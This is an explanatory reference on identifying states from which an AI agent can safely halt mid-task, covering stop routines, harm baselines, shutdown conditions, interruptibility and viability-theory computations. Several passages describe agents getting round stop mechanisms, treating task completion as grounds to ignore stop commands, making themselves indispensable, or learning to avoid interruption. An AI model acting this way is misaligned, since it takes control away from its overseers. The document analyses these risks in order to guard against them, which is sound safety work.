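# Identifying states from which an AI agent can safely halt mid-task

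## Why can it be dangerous to stop an agent halfway through a task?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. People give agents whole jobs, such as moving money between accounts, updating the software on a company's servers or arranging a meeting. Sometimes an agent has to stop before it finishes because its owner changes their mind or notices a mistake, or because the network drops. An off switch stops only the agent. Everything the agent was working on stays as it was at that moment, and for some jobs that is worse than either finishing or never starting.

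Users routinely interrupt agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a turn is the work the agent does between starting and its next pause. New users interrupted about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. The longest one in a thousand turns ran past 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 and past 45 minutes by early January 2026. An agent that works longer alone has more time to leave things half done, though these figures come from a single product for programmers and don't measure how often an interruption did any harm.

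### States, actions and doing nothing

A state is a description of everything about the situation at one moment that matters for what happens next, such as the account balances, which server runs which program, and which emails have been sent. An action is anything the agent does that may change the state. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In an agent built on a language model, the model picks the action, guided by its instructions. A task is a path through states, in which the agent keeps acting until it reaches a state that counts as done. Whoever asked for the task cares mainly about the first and last states, but a stop can leave the agent in any state between them.

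Language models act through tool calls, which are written requests for an ordinary program to carry out. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez emphasizes that a model asked to send an email only emits a request, and the program that holds the account sends the email. Because that program is conventional software, people can stop the agent by revoking the program's password, closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes next. But an agent that loses its bank password between two steps can't take the second, even if that step would have put things right.

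A no-op (short for "no operation") is the action of doing nothing for one step, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. Switching it off for good amounts to a no-op at every step from then on. Bills still fall due, orders still arrive and patients still bleed while the agent does nothing, so a no-op can be harmless in one state and disastrous in the next. Anthropic makes a related point in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. Refusing, which includes remaining passive, never breaks the constitution's absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic adds that too much refusal has serious downsides.

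### Half-finished jobs

Suppose an agent is transferring $100 from an account that holds $500 to an empty one. It debits the first account and then credits the second. The balances add up to $500 before and after the transfer, but only $400 between the two steps. If the agent stops there, the owner is missing $100. Nobody would notice this for a fraction of a second, but if it lasted a weekend, a rent payment might fail. If the agent credited the second account first, the balances would add up to $600 between the steps, and the bank would bear the loss instead of the owner.

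A software update can go wrong in the same way. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a case from 2012. The American trading firm Knight Capital began copying new code to eight servers in stages on July 27, and a technician missed the eighth. Nobody had ordered a stop, but the firm ended up in the state that a stop after seven servers would have left. On August 1, customer orders began to arrive with a marker that activated a new trading feature on the updated servers. On the eighth server, the same marker activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Because of a code change in 2005, that function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

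The seven updated servers handled their orders correctly for as long as they had the new code. The mixture of old and new code caused no trades until orders with the marker came in, so an engineer who looked at the half-updated system on a quiet Friday might have called it safe to leave alone, though it was no longer safe by Wednesday. The safety of a halfway state depends on how long it lasts and what happens outside the system in that time.

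A surgeon who walks away mid-operation leaves the patient with an open wound and possibly still ill, which is worse than either not operating or finishing the operation. Anthropic uses this example in Claude's constitution to explain why the model should ideally object before it starts a task rather than abandon it midway, since incomplete actions can do more harm than finishing or never starting. That is sensible advice for doubts that come early, but it doesn't help when a stop command arrives mid-task or a problem only shows up once the work is under way.

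### What people mean by stopping

The bluntest way to stop an agent is to cut it off immediately. It takes no further action, and the task's state stays wherever the last tool call left it. This is quick and doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A crash has the same effect, so a task that can't survive a cut-off is fragile even if nobody ever stops the agent deliberately.

A gentler way to stop an agent is to let a stop routine run after the stop command. This is a fixed series of actions, prepared in advance, that winds down the task. OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, describes an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and is turned off after sending two invitations. Two people are now keeping an hour free for a meeting that may never happen. OpenAI suggested that agents should always build a fallback beforehand, such as an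 already running script that would tell the two invitees that the agent had terminated. Because the script runs separately from the agent, it would work after a crash as well as after a stop command.

The script is hard to keep up to date. After the third invitation, it has to account for three people, and if the agent has also booked a room and ordered lunch, it has to account for those too. OpenAI conceded that this gets harder as the agent's sequences of actions grow more complex, and that some fallbacks might need a second agent to carry them out; someone would then have to be able to stop that agent too.

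An agent halts when it stops pursuing its task, either at once or after a short stop routine. People also say "stop" when they mean a handover, in which the agent stops and someone else continues the task. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, about 7% of interruptions came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, for instance by testing or deploying the code. A handover works if the person taking over knows how far the agent got and has the time and skill to carry on. OpenAI imagined a lender whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to handle the failures. If one fault takes down every chatbot at once, those employees face a hundred times the work, and lending stops. Over the years, they may also lose the skill to do it.

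Perez points out that successfully stopping a system does not undo what it has already done. A halted agent can also leave behind scheduled tasks that have yet to run and instructions that other systems have yet to act on. Knight's loss came from the positions it still held when its orders stopped: about $3.5 billion of shares that it had never meant to buy, and about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold short.

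Undoing a change can even make things worse. While the orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. According to the SEC, that set off the old function on those servers as well. Knight had restored its earlier software, but it couldn't restore the earlier state, because incoming orders on August 1 carried the marker that activated the old code. It had done no damage in July because no orders carried the marker then.

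Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls made through its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the study classified each call in isolation, so it could not show how calls combined into longer sequences. The debit in the bank transfer would probably be classified as reversible because the bank can put the money back, but if the agent stops there and nobody does, the hundred dollars are still missing.

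### Perez's four kinds of stop

Perez sorts stopping into four kinds, each with a typical system: the escalator, the process plant, the railway and agentic AI. Perez uses "agentic AI" to mean AI systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement.

An escalator is an easy case because the hazard is in plain view and anyone present may press the stop button. Even so, it needs a routine that allows a short delay, because stopping a full escalator instantly would throw some standing riders forward. Washington's Metro therefore used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about a metre and a half). An emergency stop takes effect immediately, and a needless one can injure riders. The *Granville Escalator Runaway Incident Summary Report* describes a control system that adjusts the brake to the weight on the steps, so that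 they slow at a rate chosen to avoid abrupt stops and the falls these can cause.

Fear of a harmful stop can also lead to harm. Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise the stop buttons on its escalators, because officials worried that pranksters would press them and make people fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

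Operators have to shut down a process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, in the right sequence, which somebody has to work out beforehand. The plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, and suddenly cutting the power can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent.

A stopped train is a hazard to the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book therefore required the guard of a stopped train to go back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Where a train stops also matters, so the passenger alarm on a modern train is designed to allow a later stop in a better place. If a passenger pulls it at a platform, the brakes apply. Between stations, the train keeps moving and the driver may continue to the next platform, where people can get off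 safely.

A train that looks at rest can also start moving again if its brakes depend on a running locomotive. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train of crude oil for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Too few hand brakes were on to hold the train alone, so it relied on air brakes as well, and these needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and forty-seven people died.

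According to Perez, agentic AI combines these difficulties. A stop may have to be gentle, follow a sequence and reach several parties at once. The work is spread over models, tools, cloud services and the companies that run them, so the developer, the business that deploys the agent and the operator of the computers can each stop only part of it. Perez adds that, unlike an escalator or a train, a capable agent may work out how the stop mechanism operates and act to get round it. Experiments have produced this behaviour, though Perez grants that they show it is possible, not that it is common.

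That last difficulty concerns whether the agent stops at all, not the state in which it stops. An agent that obeyed every stop command instantly would still leave the hundred dollars missing between two accounts if stopped mid-transfer, and an equally obedient surgeon would still leave the patient open.

The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but as Perez notes, it doesn't define such a state. Which states of a task allow a safe stop? Can the task's designers arrange its steps so that the agent is always in such a state, or only a few quick actions away from one?

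## What exactly makes a state safe to halt in?

Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to move its orders to a new database on a Friday evening. The agent copies the records, stops taking orders, switches the website to the new database, resumes orders, emails the customers and deletes the old database. When everything works, the shop earns $60 an hour after costs, or $1 a minute. Nobody will check on it until Monday morning, 60 hours later.

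Apart from the emails, the steps follow the order in two engineering guides, one from Google Cloud and one from AWS (*Cutover stage*). The agent turns orders off so that no customer can add one to the old database after the last copy. It then waits for the remaining changes to reach the new database, a step Google Cloud calls draining. To check that draining is over, an engineer can write one last record to the old database and wait for it to appear in the new one.

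### Resting states

The simplest safe state is one that the agent can leave exactly as it is. A resting state is a state in which the agent can do nothing for a stated time and harm stays below a stated limit. Since nobody can be certain about a whole weekend, the definition also needs a probability. A state is resting if, when the agent takes a no-op at every step from then on,

P(harm over the period T ≤ H) ≥ p

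where T is the period over which harm counts, H is the limit on harm and p is the required probability. This definition and that of a haltable state below are this reference's own, and whoever sets the task has to fill in the numbers. For the shop, let T be 60 hours, H $100 and p 99%. For now, harm means the money that the shop loses compared with leaving the old database alone.

While the agent is copying records, the shop keeps selling from the old database, so the agent could stop there for the weekend. Google Cloud notes that a failure during copying doesn't affect the working database, and engineers can reset the new one and start again. Once the agent has turned orders off, doing nothing costs $1 a minute. The loss passes the limit after 100 minutes and reaches $3,600 by Monday, so having orders off is not a resting state.

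A system can look idle in the middle of a transaction. In *Efficient Dynamic Updates of Distributed Components Through Version Consistency*, Baresi, Ghezzi and colleagues describe a login service that issues a security token, then sits idle until another program asks it to check that token. If engineers install a version with different encryption in the meantime, the check fails. The software researchers Kramer and Magee had proposed a stricter condition, quiescence, under which engineers wait until every transaction that might still use a component has finished. Similarly, the shop's agent must wait until a customer has finished paying before it switches databases. Otherwise, the basket may be in one database and the payment in the other.

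### Haltable states

The agent can't leave orders off all weekend, but it can turn them back on in about two minutes, at a cost of $2. A state is haltable if some stop routine, with probability at least p, finishes within an allowed time D, ends in a resting state and keeps total harm within H. Harm is counted from the stop command until a period T after the routine ends. Earlier harm is excluded because no stop routine can change it. Every resting state is haltable, using a stop routine with no actions.

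Let D be 15 minutes for the shop. The move has few enough steps to check by hand, but larger tasks require computations from viability theory.

| State when the stop command arrives | Is doing nothing harmless? | Stop routine | Can the agent still undo the move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some records copied, shop running on the old database | Yes | None | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| Orders off, site still on the old database | No, the shop loses $1 a minute | Turn orders back on (2 minutes) | Yes |
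| Orders off, site on the new database | No, the shop loses $1 a minute | Point the site back to the old database and turn orders on (5 minutes) | Yes, because the new database holds no new orders |
| Orders on, site on the new database | Yes, if the new database is reliable | None | Only by carrying the new orders back |
| Half of the customers emailed | Yes, apart from a few confused customers | None, or cancel emails still waiting to go out | The agent can't unsend emails, only send a correction |
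| Old database deleted | Yes, if the new database is reliable | None | Only from a backup |

All six states are haltable, and four of them are resting states. Whether the agent can undo a state is separate from whether it can halt there. For example, the agent can't stay in the state with orders off, even though that state is easy to undo. It can stay in the state it reaches by deleting the old database, which it may be unable to reverse.

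Rolling back gets harder once the new database records its first order. Until then, according to AWS, it can be as simple as restarting the old system and redirecting traffic to it. Afterwards, someone may also have to restore the new transactions to the old system. Google Cloud's remedy is to copy every change in the new database back to the old one from the moment of the switch, keeping the two in sync for days or weeks. This takes considerable work, and the agent has to set it up before the switch. Google Cloud also recommends making a final backup before anyone deletes the old database.

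A different order of steps could create an unhaltable stretch, a run of states none of which is haltable. Suppose the agent turned orders off, shut down the old database, and then spent an hour testing the new one. For the first 45 minutes of testing, a stop routine that finished the tests would take more than 15 minutes, and one that restarted the old database would take three hours and cost $180. The agent could avoid this by leaving the old database running until the tests were over.

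The definition above only predicts the consequences of a stop. It doesn't settle how an agent should respond to a stop command in an unhaltable stretch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires shutting down on request "in circumstances C", because different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Someone could fill in C with the haltable states, but an agent that read the definition itself as permission to ignore commands everywhere else would be misusing it.

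### What goes wrong without each part

Passing briefly through a state that is not resting can be the safest way to do the job. Without a stop routine, only resting states would count as safe, so the agent could never turn orders off. It would have to switch databases while customers were still ordering, and some orders would end up in the old database.

The definition of a safe state needs a limit on the harm that halting there can cause, because without one every state would qualify. The limit has to be above zero, since even a half-made copy wastes a little storage and a limit of zero would rule out almost every state.

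The allowed time prevents an agent from treating the rest of its task as a stop routine. Without it, an agent that received a stop command while orders were off could switch the site, email everyone, delete the old database and then halt. If the owner had pressed stop because the copy was corrupt, finishing the task would cause the harm they were trying to prevent. A fifteen-minute limit leaves less time for this, and the limit on harm should rule out any harmful steps that still fit.

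The period has to be long enough, since Knight Capital's half-updated servers would have counted as safe over a one-day period. Effects can also arrive after the halt, such as emails that the shop's agent has already handed to a mail service. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) deals with agents that lose track of whether an action worked. It scores them on whether they reach a safe completion by a deadline, but also counts effects that arrive after the cutoff.

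In the same paper, a task counts as complete only if every state that fits the agent's evidence meets the goal and the safety conditions. Stop routines need this precaution too. If the command to switch the shop's site times out, the agent doesn't know which database the site is using. Its stop routine should check which one before turning orders on, or at least work in both cases.

An average can't replace the probability, because a state can have a good average outcome and still carry too high a chance of a large loss. Suppose the new database is faster than the old one and brings in an extra $200 on 19 weekends in 20. On the other weekend, it fails as soon as the agent has gone, and the shop loses $3,600. Halting there leaves the shop $10 better off on average, but it fails the 99% requirement because there is a 5% chance of losing 36 times the limit.

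Averages hide such tails in practice. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard methods for training agents to stay within a safety budget, here 25 penalty points per run. Simulated robots had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. Across three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the trained robots also exceeded the budget on average. With one method, though, the average on one task was 19 points, within the budget, while the worst tenth of runs averaged 139. Someone who looked only at the overall average would have called that method safe. The runs were whole tasks, not halts.

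The definition limits how often harm exceeds $100 but not by how much, so with p at 99%, a state with a 1% chance of ruining the shop still passes. Tetteh and Fleming use the average loss in the worst 10% of runs, which depends on how large the worst losses are. A simpler fix is to add a second pair of numbers, such as a 99.99% chance of losing less than $5,000.

### Harm compared with what?

So far, harm has meant a loss compared with leaving the old database alone. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm as how much better off a person would have been if the agent had taken some default action instead. They compare the two outcomes within each possible course of events and count only the cases in which the person is worse off, so a benefit in one case can't cancel harm in another.

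Their example is a disease that kills half of the people who have it if nobody treats them. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive, so survival rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments. But the first never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, whereas the second kills some people who would have recovered without it, amounting to 10% of all patients.

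Whether an outcome counts as harm depends on the default it is compared with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a patient who dies because an AI system overlooked an operable tumour. The family compares this with a human diagnosis, which would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that the system is more accurate than people overall, so the fair comparison is with other outcomes the same system could have produced. The paper treats this as a disagreement about the right default, and its definition of harm deliberately leaves that choice open.

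The outcome of halting a half-finished task can be compared with at least three baselines: a fixed neutral level, never having started, and finishing the task. These comparisons give different results in a modified version of the shop example. The old database has begun to crash, so the shop would lose $400 over the weekend if the agent had never started. If the agent finished, the shop would earn $3,600. The emails now contain links that customers need in order to log in, and the agent halts after resuming orders but before sending any emails. Few customers can buy anything, and the shop loses $50.

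| Harm measured against | Result for comparison | Verdict on halting, with a limit of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral level, here breaking even | $0 | $50 of harm, within the limit |
| Never having started | $400 loss | No harm, the shop is $350 better off |
| Finishing the task | $3,600 profit | $3,650 of harm, far over the limit |

Measuring the harm of halting against the finished task makes any valuable job look dangerous to stop. Even refusing to start would count as $4,000 of harm to the shop. An agent that used this measure could nearly always find a reason to carry on.

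Using a neutral level means blaming the agent for problems it inherited. The shop was going to lose $400 before the agent did anything, so not even the initial state would be safe to halt in. In the original example, though, an agent could lose a healthy shop's whole $3,600 profit, and the shop would count as unharmed because it still broke even.

The best baseline is usually what would have happened if the agent had never started, because comparing against it isolates what the unfinished work made worse. This baseline should include what people would have done instead, since a patient whose surgeon never began might have found another surgeon. A known weakness is that the comparison misses harm when the same outcome would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where a rebel group was about to kill everyone. A simple comparison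 finds no harm, although the drone plainly harmed the refugees. Likewise, an agent that left orders off all weekend would seem harmless if the old database was about to fail for good. Beckers and colleagues avoid this problem by also asking what actually caused the bad outcome.

A legal phrase such as "halt in a safe state" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses the baseline as well as the five parts of the definition.

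### Abortable plans

In *Abortable plans*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) drew a similar distinction between shutting down and aborting. In his example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and it starts by building tiny self-copying machines to do the painting. A shutdown button would stop the AI, but the machines might carry on. An AI with an abort button would build the machines so that they and all their copies would quietly destroy themselves whenever ordered to, with very little further action by the AI. The completed part of the plan and the abort routine would together need to have minimum impact on the world.

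An abort routine is a stop routine, and Yudkowsky's requirement that it work at any time means the plan can have no stretch in which the agent can't safely halt. But the entry specifies no allowed time, probability or period, and it limits impact instead of harm. Once the shop has resumed orders on the new database, the agent can halt and leave a healthy shop behind. To abort with minimum impact, it might have to carry the new orders back and restore the old database, which would be more work and could go wrong. One advantage of measuring impact is that it includes damage nobody thought to list as a harm.

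### Caution and the indispensable agent

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, gave a mathematical version of the requirement that stopping should do no harm. In their model, an agent acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent responds. A number U, the person's utility, measures how good the outcome is for that person, with 0 as a neutral level. A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0, where E means the expected value, an average weighted by probability. They define three conditions:

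- Obedience: if the person requests a shutdown, the agent is certain to shut down, along with any other agents that it has created.
- Vigilance: the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent proceed has a lower expected utility than shutting it down. The agent has to ensure this, for instance by not deceiving the person.
- Caution: E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0, so that shutting the agent down would leave the person no worse off than the neutral level on average.

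Together, these guarantee a beneficial policy. To see why, divide up the situations that the person might face according to what they know when they decide. In some of them, proceeding looks worse than shutting down. Vigilance then guarantees a request and obedience guarantees a shutdown, so the person gets the utility that comes with a shutdown. In all the other situations, letting the agent proceed is at least as good as shutting it down. The person therefore does at least as well in every situation as if the agent had always shut down. Averaging over the situations gives

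E[U] ≥ E[U with shutdown] ≥ 0

where the last step is caution.

Without the caution condition, an agent could meet the other two by making itself indispensable. Suppose the shop's agent routes every order through itself. Over a weekend, its pricing mistakes leave the shop $100 worse off than if the agent had never started, but switching it off would stop all orders and leave the shop $3,600 worse off. A vigilant owner would therefore leave it on, and the agent never disobeys because nobody asks it to shut down. But it fails the test of caution, because E[U with shutdown] is −$3,600 when utility is measured relative to never having started.

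This fits a result in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. Corrigibility is roughly an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An agent can respond to every correction and still do more harm than good, or ignore every correction and still do more good than harm.

Caution is close to the idea of a haltable state. The model contains only one request, but Carey and Everitt note that one can set up the same problem again at each step of a longer task, which would mean checking at each step how harmful a shutdown would be. They also distinguish shutdown from unplugging the system, which could be dangerous if it ran an electricity network. Ideally, they write, the agent should stop influencing the world and "responsibly return control back to the user". A stop routine would be one way to do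 that.

But caution is a condition on the average outcome, so the database that fails on one weekend in 20 would pass, since halting there leaves the shop $10 better off on average. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) paraphrases caution as "It is never harmful to shut down", which is much stricter than the formula. Carey and Everitt partly address this problem by assuming that U already reflects the person's dislike of risk, so that a large loss counts for more than its dollar amount. If U only adds up dollars, it is safer to consider the probability of harm separately.

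Another difficulty is that caution and vigilance both depend on the person's true utility function. As Carey and Everitt admit, anyone who had that function could build an agent to maximize it and would have much less need for shutdown requests. A limit on lost sales over a weekend is easier to write down and check, but it ignores any harm that nobody wrote down.

### Haltable is not the same as interruptible

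In machine learning research, "interruptible" has a different meaning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more important, so the robot earns a reward of 1 for each box it fetches and 0.6 for each box it sorts. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors because it treats the person's interventions as part of the job.

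Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act in the long run as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether an agent does so depends on how it learns. With Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error, the agent estimates an action's value by assuming it will take the best available action next. Its estimates can therefore be correct even if people often prevent it from taking that next action, as long as it still tries every action often enough. With Sarsa, a similar method, the agent bases its estimates on what it actually does next, including when it is interrupted, so it learns to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa makes the agent safely interruptible.

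None of this concerns the state an interruption leaves the task in. During an interruption, the agent follows a separate interruption policy, which might make it step away from a cliff or stop moving at once. The proofs hold for any interruption policy, including one that freezes the shop's agent with orders off. The agent would learn nothing wrong from that interruption, but the shop would still lose $3,600. Conversely, an agent could pass only through haltable states and still learn to avoid being stopped.

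The two aims can even conflict. An agent that expects no interruptions has no reason to prepare for a stop, but one that plans around interruptions may start to avoid them. In a small example from Orseau and Armstrong, an agent can earn 0.9 per step in a place where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route where people may sometimes force it to earn nothing. With later rewards discounted by half at each step, staying put is worth 1.8. The route is worth less than 1.75 if interruptions happen at least half of the time at the point where they are possible. An agent that maximizes its reward while allowing for interruptions therefore never goes where people could interrupt it.

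Some recent writers use "interruptibility" more broadly. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. An agent in the middle of a stretch where it can't safely halt would not be interruptible in this sense, although it might be in Orseau and Armstrong's.

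In their conclusion, Orseau and Armstrong mention scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at 2 a.m. every night. They wrote that the agent should accept such an interruption and also arrange its current tasks so that the pause does as little damage as possible. They left this to future work and thought it might need "a completely different solution".

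## How does viability theory find the states from which a safe stop is still possible?

The shop's move to a new database has six states, so a person can look for a stop routine from each by hand. A task with thousands of states needs a method that finds all the haltable ones together. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics associated mainly with Jean-Pierre Aubin, provides one.

*Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) says the theory began in 1976 as an attempt to express the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* in mathematics. Chance means that a state can have more than one possible future. Necessity means that the system must stay within certain physical, biological or economic limits at every moment. Aubin and colleagues pick a property, such as never breaking the limits, and look for every starting state from which at least one future has it. The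 usual way to study such a system is to pick a starting state and work out what can happen from there.

### Limits, kernels and basins

Let K be the set of states within the limits. For a car heading towards a wall, K contains every state in which the car hasn't hit the wall, even one in which it is a metre away at full speed, so being in K doesn't guarantee that the car can still stop in time. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. The spaceship has five possible positions, and at each step it can fire its thrusters at either of two strengths or fall. In position 5 it has crashed. In position 4 it hasn't crashed yet but can't avoid crashing. From positions 1, 2 and 3 it can stay up forever.

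Those three positions are the spaceship's viability kernel, the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps a system within its limits forever. A capture basin is the set of states from which some choice of actions brings the system to a target in finite time and keeps it within its limits on the way.

A system can be in the viability kernel and still have no way to stop safely. Suppose that there is a dock at position 1 and that the crew can't safely turn off the engines anywhere else. In position 3 the spaceship can hover, but it can no longer climb to positions 1 and 2. It is in the viability kernel because it can keep going safely forever, but it is outside the capture basin of the dock because it can never get there to stop.

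Haltable states therefore form a capture basin. The target is the set of resting states, and the limit is the harm the task's owner allows after a stop command. Aubin's (1999) lecture notes, *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, also define a capture basin with a deadline, which contains only the states from which the system can reach the target in time. If the deadline is the allowed time D, and we ignore chance for now, this basin is exactly the set of haltable states.

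Aubin builds on a theorem that Mitio Nagumo published in 1942. Whether a smoothly moving system can stay in a set depends only on how it can move at the set's edge, because well inside the set it can briefly move in any direction without leaving. At the edge, the system has to move along the edge or back inside. If an agent can choose between actions, at least one of them must move the system this way. The viability kernel is the largest set within the limits that passes this test. Software tasks move in separate steps, so the test is simpler and requires only that, from every state in the set, some action leads to a state in the set.

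### Working backwards from the resting states

The computation starts where a stop should end:

1. Start with the set of resting states.
2. Go through all other states within the harm limit. If the agent has an action there whose possible outcomes all lie in the set so far, add the state to the set and note the action.
3. Repeat step 2 with the larger set until nothing more is added.

If C₀ is the set of resting states, each pass computes

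Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {states within the limit where some action has all its possible outcomes in Cₖ}

Every pass but the last adds at least one state, so the computation must end if the number of states is finite. The recorded actions give a stop routine for every state in the set. Each action leads to a state added in an earlier pass, so the routine can't loop.

In the shop example, the state with orders off and the site still on the old database joins the set on the first pass, because turning orders back on takes two minutes and leads to a resting state. If the agent has switched the site to the new database but hasn't tested it, turning orders on might crash the database, so that action doesn't qualify. The untested state still joins on the second pass, because the agent can point the site back to the old database in three minutes, which leads to the state added on the first pass.

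The computation also has to add up the time and harm on the way to a resting state. The switched but untested state needs three minutes plus two, which is within the allowed fifteen. If the agent had already shut down the old database, its state would still be in the capture basin without a deadline, but it wouldn't be haltable, because the only sure way to a resting state would be the three-hour restart.

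The algorithm for a viability kernel instead starts with all the states within the limits and repeatedly removes those that have no action sure to stay in the remaining set, until there are none left to remove. If the computer runs out of time, the unfinished kernel still contains states from which the agent can't be sure of staying within the limits, whereas an unfinished capture basin only lacks some haltable states, which makes an agent that relies on it too cautious.

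### Staying within the set

An agent that starts in a haltable state and only takes actions whose possible outcomes are all haltable will have a stop routine available whenever a stop command arrives. It also always has a permitted action, since it can take a no-op in a resting state and the first action of the stop routine anywhere else. But it may never finish its task, because the only way forward might lead through unhaltable states. A later section describes how engineers can enforce this rule with a filter that checks each action before it takes effect.

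The argument assumes that a resting state remains one. The shop's old database, for example, might run on a licence that expires at 6 a.m. on Monday. At 6 p.m. on Friday the agent can leave the database alone for the required 60 hours. An hour later only 59 hours are left, so the same state no longer counts as resting. If the agent cannot renew the licence, it has left the haltable set by doing nothing. The oil train at Lac-Mégantic was likewise at rest only as long as its brakes held their air.

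*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), a study of how to manage environmental systems sustainably, shows that a capture basin lies inside the viability kernel if the target is itself viable, meaning that a system that has reached the target can stay there forever. Without this condition, a system may reach the target and still be forced out of the safe states later.

Few resting states last forever, but lasting until someone takes over may be enough. If T is the time left until the owner arrives on Monday at 6 a.m., it shrinks as fast as the time left on the licence, and the shop is safe as long as the owner is punctual. The computation must then treat the current time as part of the state. Aubin does the same for systems whose rules change over time, adding a clock as a variable that advances at a constant rate.

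### A braking car

A car approaching a wall is a numerical example of the backward computation. Its state is its speed and its distance from the wall. Suppose braking reduces its speed by 5 m/s every second.

From 5 m/s, the car stops in one second and travels 2.5 m, since its average speed is 2.5 m/s. From 10 m/s, it travels 7.5 m in the first second and is then at 5 m/s, from where it needs the 2.5 m already worked out. That makes 10 m. From 15 m/s it needs another 12.5 m, or 22.5 m in all, and from 20 m/s another 17.5 m, or 40 m in all. The general formula for the stopping distance at speed v and braking rate a is

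v² / 2a

which gives 20² / 10 = 40 m. The haltable states are those in which the wall is at least this far away.

Nagumo's condition holds at the edge of this set. At 20 m/s and exactly 40 m from the wall, full braking shortens the car's stopping distance as fast as it shortens the distance to the wall, so the car moves along the edge of the set until it comes to rest at the wall. Any gentler braking takes it out of the set. At the same speed but 100 m away, the car could brake, coast or accelerate for a while and still stop in time. Heim and colleagues measure the safety of a state by the number of actions that keep the system in the viability kernel. At position 3 in their spaceship example, there is one such action.

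Now suppose that one second passes between the command to stop and the moment the brakes work. The car travels 20 m in that second, so it needs 60 m to stop. If the command comes 50 m from the wall, which would be enough without the delay, the car has only 30 m left when the brakes engage and hits the wall at 10 m/s. The stopping distance also depends on what the car does during the delay. If it is still accelerating at 2 m/s², it travels 21 m and reaches 22 m/s, then needs another 48.4 m to stop, for a total of 69.4 m.

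A stop command therefore takes effect in a later state than the one in which it was given. When the shop owner presses stop, the agent may be waiting for a tool call to finish, with the next one already queued. A stop routine chosen for the state on the owner's screen could start from the wrong place. The agent has to stay in states from which it would still be haltable after the longest possible delay, whatever it might do in the meantime.

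### The amber light

A driver approaching a traffic light that turns amber has two safe options: stop before the junction or get across before the light turns red. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) used mathematical analysis and observations of drivers to show that a badly timed light can make both impossible.

For example, a car approaches a junction at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The driver needs one second to react and can brake comfortably at 3 m/s². To clear the junction, the car has to travel 20 m past the stop line, which is the width of the junction plus the car's length. The light stays amber for 3 seconds.

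- To stop, the driver needs 15 m for the reaction and 15² / 6 = 37.5 m for braking, or 52.5 m in all.
- To clear the junction at the same speed, the driver can use the 45 m that the car covers in 3 seconds. Since 20 m of this lie beyond the stop line, the car must be within 25 m of the line when the light changes.

A driver between 25 m and 52.5 m from the line can neither stop nor clear in time. A car at this speed takes almost two seconds to cross this unhaltable 27.5 m stretch.

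The zone disappears if the amber lasts long enough for a driver 52.5 m away to cover that distance and the 20 m beyond it. This takes 72.5 / 15 ≈ 4.8 seconds. For a reaction time t, a speed v, a braking rate a and a clearing distance L, the amber needs to last at least

t + v / 2a + L / v

seconds. Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) confirmed in a later review that timing the amber by the 1960 formula can eliminate the dilemma for cars approaching at the speed limit.

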